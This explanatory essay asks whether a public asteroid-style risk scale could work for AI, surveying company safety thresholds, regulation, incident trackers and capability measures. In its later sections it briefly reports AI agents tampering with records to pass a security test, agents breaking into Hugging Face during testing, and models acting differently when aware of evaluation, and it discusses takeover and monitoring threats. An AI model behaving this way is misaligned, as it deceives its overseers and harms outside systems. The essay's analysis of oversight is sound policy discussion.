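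Tommaso Dorigo, a particle physicist, proposed a "Torino scale for AI" on the website Science 2.0 after signing the 2023 open letter that called for a moratorium on AI development. He rates seven threats separately, including stock market disruption, loss of trust in news, job losses, AI weapons and a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. He considers each over ten years, thirty years and the longer term.

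Dorigo sorts likelihood into five bands, divided at 0.01%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and severity into three. Threats with limited effects score from 0 to 4, and those that could cause major disruption from 4 to 8. A threat to human existence scores 9 if its likelihood is below 0.01% and 10 if it is higher, so the superintelligence scores 9 or 10 regardless of its estimated likelihood.

Dorigo's rules are much harsher than the Torino scale he was copying. An asteroid like the dinosaur-killer scores 6 on the Torino scale if it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting, and 1 if the chance is 1 in 2 million. Dorigo's rules would give 10 and 9. Unlike the Torino scale, his rules have no probability below which an existential threat scores 0, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction outranks a major disruption that is more likely than not. He wanted to direct attention to the threats with the largest product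 of likelihood and severity, but this ranking does that only if one considers extinction almost infinitely bad.

The score also depends heavily on the severity band. Dorigo describes AI weapons as medium to high in severity and low in likelihood over ten years. They score 10 if their severity is high and about 5 if it is medium.

He admits that his assessments are "totally arbitrary" and says they can't justify decisions about resources. He offers the numbers so that people, from social media to government, will disagree with them and explain why. This seems a reasonable way to start an argument, and he claims less for his numbers than Turchin and Denkenberger claim for their colours.

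### What a model could help someone do

AI companies rate their own models by dangerous capability. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

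Anthropic has since given up most of the numbering. In 2024 it stopped using "ASL" to describe models and kept the term only for sets of safeguards. In 2025 it dropped a plan to define each new level in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This makes it difficult to grade AI on any single scale, since a model may be strong in biology but poor at sabotage.

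Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets four separate thresholds.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures |
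| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | A model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detection and response |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on a system that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much likelier | Report publicly on its abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
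| Automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test models systematically and publish reports with outside review |

The policy also lists stricter safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt at each threshold, but that it can't commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay development in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when they have all shown that they can contain the risk and it has not yet matched them. The argument about competitors is serious, but crossing a threshold no longer stops a model automatically.

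Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, before release and judged that it had reached CB-1, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It fell short of CB-2 because it couldn't do the work of rare experts. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in some sensitive areas than another version of the same model, and Anthropic lets only vetted people and organisations use it directly. Products with identical abilities can therefore have different safeguards, depending on who has access.

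The research threshold is harder to apply. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of progress in one. If the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly account for much of the change. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, and acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

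Four months later, on 10 November, the company declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus, shortly before its shares went on sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based the decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with that model and dated 9 November, says that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers where the company's research is heading.

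Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for a model that clearly qualified. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in an earlier version of the prospectus, the company admitted it had not always noticed sharp accelerations immediately and might miss one in future.

Some observers, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, doubt that companies will keep to thresholds they can rewrite. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act as if a threshold had been crossed when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it.

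Anthropic's record partly supports him. The company revised its research threshold in April and July 2026 and its threshold for new weapons in May. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold then in force, but found this hard to establish and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The November declaration counts against the first half of his prediction, because the company announced that a threshold had been crossed when no released model had crossed it.

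Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessments. The board and an independent trust must also approve any assessment that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. The company publishes a redacted report every three to six months and shows the full version to at least 200 employees.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case in a series of claims, such as that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also includes Claude's review of the assessment of Claude. The report is public, but it is a technical argument for specialists. Lay readers could also easily misjudge its wording, since the experiment with climate phrases found that people take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than scientists intend.

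Other companies use different levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, had two levels, High and Critical, in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI required adequate safeguards before it released a model that reached High, and during development of a model that reached Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "Critical Capability Levels" in similar areas, and the company committed to prepare a response when a model approached one. Both companies test their own models and judge the results themselves.

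OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's CB-1 describe nearly the same ability, but there is no agreed way to translate one company's levels into another's. The lack of a common scale matters more now that, according to GovAI, the companies' frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### A common set of tiers

The memo *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) followed a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes that all developers use comparable risk tiers, meaning categories of AI system tied in advance to required safeguards. The tiers would grade expected harm, which, like a Torino level, depends on both likelihood and severity. The memo suggests something like "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable".

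In one illustration with invented numbers, a fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable at a probability of 85% but not 95%, while a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% but not 5%.

A capability test alone can't provide these numbers. It gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better techniques may later draw more out of the same model. The expected harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, how skilled they are and whether they can get past the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed than companies to study malicious groups, so the two would have to share information.

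They think cybersecurity is the most promising place to start. Organisations already report attacks, and AI will probably break into weak systems before hardened ones, so small harms should give some warning of large ones. For risks that nobody can quantify, such as losing control of an AI system, they recommend tiers based on written scenarios. The worst tier would be the full scenario, and lower tiers would be parts of it. If scenarios don't work either, they would base the tiers on capabilities.

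Developers would assign a tier before training, based on the planned computing power and data, and revise it during training, before release and afterwards. A released model could move up a tier without changing, for instance if a skilled new group of attackers appeared or somebody found a way around its safeguards. Each tier would include a safety margin for measurement error, and more serious tiers would have larger margins.

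The memo leaves open what a tier should require of a company. Under a "risk budget", companies could choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that brought a system down to an acceptable tier. Or a regulator could prescribe the safeguards regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think prescribing them might suit a period when the science is young and regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. If attackers could remove the safeguards, a very capable system might belong in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer did.

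They are firmer that the public and governments, not the companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, older industries where government agencies already commonly define acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet the standard. The US nuclear regulator, for example, expects operators to keep the chance of a damaged reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If all of the roughly 95 US reactors were at that limit, about one such accident would be expected per century.

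Regulators can set a number like that because engineers can estimate from experience how often pumps and valves fail. Caputo and colleagues give no comparable estimate for any AI system, and their tiers remain a proposal. They published the memo partly for policymakers and the public, who could use the tiers to see how much risk society was accepting.

### Harm that has already happened

Rating past incidents is easier because it doesn't require prediction. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a severity scale to the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports that members of the public and specialists submit. The scale has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, for each of 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm and child sexual exploitation. A single incident can receive several ratings.

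A language model reads the reports and assigns the levels. According to the tracker's page, its ratings match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two independent experts' ratings match each other. This is encouraging for consistency, but the ratings can be no better than the reports, which people submit voluntarily and in varying detail. A rise in recorded severe incidents could mean more harm or just more reporting, and MIT advises treating trends as indicative only.

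The nuclear industry has a more established scale for the same purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to help authorities tell the public quickly how serious an event was. It runs from 0 to 7, with incidents at levels 1 to 3 and accidents at levels 4 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials in the country concerned assign the level, using technical criteria for the effects on people and the environment, the state of radiation barriers and the failure of safety systems.

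Those ratings can change too. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then at 5, and a month after the accident at 7, a level that only Chernobyl had reached before. It made the last change because officials had learned more about how much radiation had escaped, not because the reactors had become more dangerous.

The nuclear scale also covers near misses. A fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain in 1989 released no radiation, but it is a level 3 event because it disabled so many safety systems. On the MIT scale, Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question, so an AI system that nearly caused a disaster would get the same rating as one that caused a trivial problem. The tracker also does not measure harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates incidents one at a time.

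Its website is open to anyone, but it works as a research database. No official announces a level after an AI accident, and thirteen ratings would be hard to fit in a headline. Reporters can quote a single number from the nuclear scale, though that number doesn't show whether an accident contaminated land or injured workers.

### What a system is for

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, grades AI mainly by its use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, as an unacceptable risk. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people qualify for credit, and companies that supply such systems must manage the risks, document the systems and provide for human oversight. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to disclose that they are AI. Everything else, including most spam filters and video games, counts as minimal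 risk and carries few or no new duties.

Legislators chose the categories, and suppliers usually classify their own products, mostly by their purpose. This is quicker and more predictable than estimating a probability, but it can put very different risks in the same category. For example, a program that ranks job applicants for one café and one that ranks them for a national employer are both in a high-risk field.

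Novelli and colleagues made this criticism in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023), while the law was still a proposal. They argued that grading by broad fields of application could lead regulators to misjudge the size of a risk, especially with general-purpose AI, whose uses are varied and hard to predict. They proposed keeping the four categories but assigning them to specific scenarios, using the approach of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This approach breaks risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, much as Rumpf did for asteroids.

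The final law moved partly in this direction. A supplier in a high-risk field can avoid the high-risk category by documenting that its system does only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk. General-purpose models have their own rules, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check this measure of size, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do or who will use it.

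Scenarios would probably give more accurate ratings, but they would take more work and leave more room for dispute. A company can check whether it sells recruitment software, but showing how exposed and how vulnerable the applicants are would be much harder.

The Act's categories are written for companies and regulators. Most people will encounter them only indirectly, for instance when a chatbot has to identify itself as a machine. The law also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, where a job applicant could in principle look up the software that ranked them.

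## Whether a public scale like Torino could work for AI

Companies and regulators write most AI risk scales for each other, so the public hears about the risk mainly from individual researchers, who choose their own words and numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). In November Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (transcript in Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including a president, can stop them.

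Hubinger and Christiano warned of different events over different periods, so few readers could tell whose warning was more serious. Astronomers had the same difficulty in 1999, when one stock phrase described two probabilities that differed by a factor of a million. Turchin and Denkenberger believe the public overrates asteroid risk compared with AI risk, and they think a common scale would help correct this. Caputo and colleagues add that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, while each company reports only its own risk.

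An AI scale might also have to raise concern, whereas the Torino scale was reworded to calm it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion. Members of the public gave 35%.

That is a good reason to want a scale, but whether anyone can build one depends on how far AI shares the features of asteroids that made Binzel's scale possible.

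### A probability that others can recalculate

Sentry and NEODyS calculate impact probabilities from the same measurements and the same laws of motion, so when their results differ, their operators can look for the reason. Christiano said he had no quantitative model of an AI takeover and no similar past events to consult, and that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion."

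Those opinions range from near zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of catastrophe from 46% (Christiano) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) attributes a figure of effectively zero to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. A 2023 survey asked 1,321 AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a similar question from an audience at Harvard was between 40% and 60%, though its members had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

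Some of the spread in estimates arises because people answer different questions. Christiano's 46%, from his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, was the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In September 2026, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he said the odds of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI as fast as they could. These estimates could all be consistent, since they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions.

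Even if everyone agreed on the question, AI's level on such a scale would depend on a guess about the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and asked experts how likely AI was to cause one. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI improved slowly and 1% if it improved rapidly. An asteroid just big enough to cause a global catastrophe would be at Torino level 2 with a 0.08% chance of impact, and the official text would advise no public concern. With a 1% chance it would be at level 7, where the text calls for international contingency planning.

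Experts might come to agree more, but that would remove only part of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier report on the same panel, that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The Torino scale allows for wide disagreement about probability, because it puts a possible global catastrophe at level 7 for any probability from 1% to 99%. Hubinger, Christiano and the median researcher of 2023 would all have put AI at level 7. But since that level covers both 5% and 95%, readers would learn little from it except that these people take the danger seriously.

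Turchin and Denkenberger try to avoid this problem by grading AI by the precautions it requires, which is plausible for people who already think the risk is substantial. Someone who believes in a 10% chance of disaster and someone who believes in 50% would probably both want tight security and outside inspections. But according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible near-term path to extinction, although he worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The L.A. Times also reports that some industry leaders oppose guardrails they consider unnecessary because they want the United States to control the most powerful models. Assigning AI a colour on a scale can't settle that dispute. A government could still adopt a grade based on precautions, but people should read it as a policy rather than a finding.

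### Something to measure instead of energy

Astronomers can make a rough estimate of an asteroid's impact energy from its brightness and speed. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a comparable measure for AI models in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

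L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The table gives Pachocki's figures, measured on OpenAI's internal code. The third column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

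| Model | Loss | Probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One condition for crossing a limit might be having a better way to monitor a model than reading its written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the proposal on 30 November. They described perplexity as the company's closest approximation of "model IQ", to be used alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence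 Control Question* (2026).

Physics connects an explosion's energy to the damage it causes, but nothing similar connects a model's perplexity to danger. Engineers can estimate how far away a 10 MT explosion would break windows, but Pachocki concedes that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and that he doesn't know what will appear near a loss of 0.7.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss depends only on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic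 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures Kaplan compared for four OpenAI models. The last column is a general capability index that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it becomes a target. They might hold pretraining just within the limit and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

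No developer has yet had a limit to game, so gaming is only a prediction, but outsiders would find it hard to catch. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code and that third parties can't verify them. OpenAI and Anthropic also test on different data. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan therefore thinks readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights.

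Pachocki had already admitted that loss is hard to compare across companies and misses the gains from later training, but he still thinks it will remain informative after other tests have become too easy. The history of OpenAI's models partly supports both men. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply. Loss would have reflected little of the progress made in those three years, but it would have reflected the latest improvement.

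Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside companies. This seems to protect better than a limit on loss alone, but it gives up the single quantity that a Torino-type scale needs. Test scores can't easily supply that quantity. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much. Binzel multiplied energy by a power of the probability, and multiplying makes no sense with scores that only rank models.

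A more promising option is to measure severity by the harm itself, in lives or money lost. That could work for cyberattacks, but Caputo and colleagues think the severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

### What counts as normal

Astronomers can compare a possible impact with the background rate. No AI takeover has happened, so there is no such rate for AI.

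The Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests using the risk from all other catastrophes as the background for AI risk. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI, twice as much as to everything else together. If AI progresses slowly, the share is about 30%, a little under half of the rest. A Palermo-style logarithm of these ratios would be +0.3 for rapid progress and −0.4 for slow progress.

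The ratio of AI risk to background risk can be calculated, but both numbers are opinions. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it. If they are right, there is no separate background risk to compare AI with.

Cybercrime has a real baseline in the losses people report to the FBI, which reached nearly $21 billion for cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it progresses rapidly. Anyone will be able to compare those forecasts with the FBI's total for that year. But the baseline is rising, and reported losses in 2025 were about double the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. A scale of AI cyber risk would need a fixed reference year, and officials would have to explain every few years why the same rating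 now meant a larger loss.

### Assessors with nothing to gain

JPL has no commercial stake in the asteroids it rates, whereas Anthropic assesses models that it also sells. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A company in that position has an obvious reason to rate its products as safe. Cynics quoted by the L.A. Times suspect that large AI companies instead stress the dangers, to attract rules that would keep out new competitors. Infobae reports a similar suspicion about safety organisations, which raise money more easily when the danger seems urgent.

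In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic, spending about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase probably came from AI itself. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

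Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for automated research. Anthropic's declaration came five days after the report, so outsiders were at least as quick as the company to reach that conclusion.

Readers still had to take much of this on trust because Anthropic had blacked out some of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a road map" to go faster. Asteroid odds are easier to check, since an amateur with the right software could recalculate them for 2024 YR4.

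Anthropic and OpenAI also widened outside access that autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI named four outside groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

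These arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal law that would have government agencies or licensed organisations test models and let a regulator ban a dangerous one. In September California's governor signed two laws. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

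A public scale might help here, because a single level reveals very little, while a detailed report on a model's abilities contains secrets that a company can reasonably want to protect. An inspector with full access and a legal right to publish the level could inform the public without publishing the evidence, much as a bank supervisor does. That would be enough for most readers, though it requires more trust than the Torino scale does.

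Inspectors may soon need AI's help to do their work. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that people will find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI.

### A hazard that reacts to its rating

The orbit of asteroid 2024 YR4 was the same at Torino level 3 as at level 0, but AI developers and their rivals can read AI ratings and respond to them. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety work, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. If a high rating obliges one company to stop, its competitors benefit. McCandlish's worry about a road map suggests that competitors could also learn from a rating which methods work.

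AI models may behave differently when they are being tested. Astronomers may misjudge how dark an asteroid is, but observing it doesn't change it. Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated or trained. Kaplan reports that Anthropic's larger recent models do better on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but he cautions that growing awareness of testing complicates the result. In his lecture, Christiano described AI agents that tampered with records to get a good mark in a security test.

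Warnings are meant to provoke a reaction. At high Torino levels, governments are also meant to plan, and a deflection mission would change the asteroid's path. The harder problem is judging the warning afterwards. The L.A. Times lists the Y2K computer bug among the feared disasters that people prevented by fixing problems as they emerged. If officials rated AI red, companies took precautions and nothing happened, some people might credit the precautions while others might conclude that the danger had been invented.

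The best way to keep a rating from becoming false when people act on it is to state its condition in the rating itself, such as "if nobody does more than now". Christiano's estimate of even odds, for example, applies only if developers take the fastest and easiest route, and he hopes the real probability is much lower because they won't.

### More observations, same uncertainty

Astronomers can keep observing the same asteroid until they know its orbit, but AI researchers have to assess new models every few months, and their tests become outdated. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Christiano cites a test based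 on ten-hour freelance jobs, on which AI systems improved from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

New evidence can also raise the estimate. Before METR's report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two-thirds in two months, though he had low confidence in the figures. An AI rating therefore couldn't include the Torino scale's statement that new observations will most likely return the object to level 0.

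A rating based on a model's abilities would also tend not to fall, since later tests can raise the estimate of what the model can do but rarely lower it. Better safeguards could lower the rating of the whole system, but without them the public might see the same high level for years, as Americans did with the colour-coded terrorism alerts.

Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked, however. By 2035 we will know whether AI has caused an event that killed 50 people or cost $100 billion, if investigators can agree on the cause. The expert panel's answers imply a roughly 30% chance of such an event by then. Checking enough forecasts like this one would show whose estimates deserve trust, which can't be learned from forecasts of extinction.

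### What could be built

A severity scale for AI incidents is the closest to working now. Investigators would grade harm that had already happened, so they would not need to estimate its probability, and a developer could not change the grade by changing the test. Investigators would still need to be independent of the company involved, and the law would need to require companies to report incidents.

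The scale would also need a rule for near misses. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano describes the harm from this and similar events as very small, but he thinks the break-in unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. A scale based only on damage would rate the incident near the bottom, even though it was worth publicising because of what it might have become.

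Capability thresholds can work for companies and regulators if outsiders check them. For the public, a sentence such as "this model could help a person with basic training make a known chemical weapon" is clearer than a number, especially since nobody knows how a given level of skill in biology compares with the same level in sabotage.

Current estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe aren't a sound basis for assigning a Torino-style level. Annual surveys that ask the same question, with a date and a stated assumption, would be a more honest way to inform the public. Newspapers could report that the median expert estimate had risen from 1% to 3%, and readers would know that this was a change of opinion.

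### The cost of a wrong rating

A level from 0 to 10 looks calculated even when it isn't. If experts put AI at 7 one year and at 5 the next, people would ask what had changed, and the experts would have no new measurement to point to, as astronomers do when they refine an asteroid's orbit. People might then lose trust in the AI rating and also in better-founded ones, such as those for cyberattacks. A rating that is too high could also delay useful products, and Caputo and colleagues note that AI's benefits are still too hard to estimate to weigh properly against its risks.

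A rating that was too low would probably do more harm than one that was too high. Astronomers usually have years to correct an asteroid's rating as they continue to observe it. Christiano, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), thinks that AI risk assessment is not yet mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Companies also use new models internally before the public hears of them, so a dangerous model could be in use before anyone had published a level for it. Kaplan proposes that companies wait for a time before using a new model to develop its successor.

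The wording of the lowest level would matter most. Level 0 on the Torino scale can be labeled "no hazard" because astronomers have calculated that the object will almost certainly miss or is too small to do much damage. AI testers who find nothing dangerous know only that they have found nothing so far, so the lowest level of an AI scale would need a label such as "no hazard found yet."
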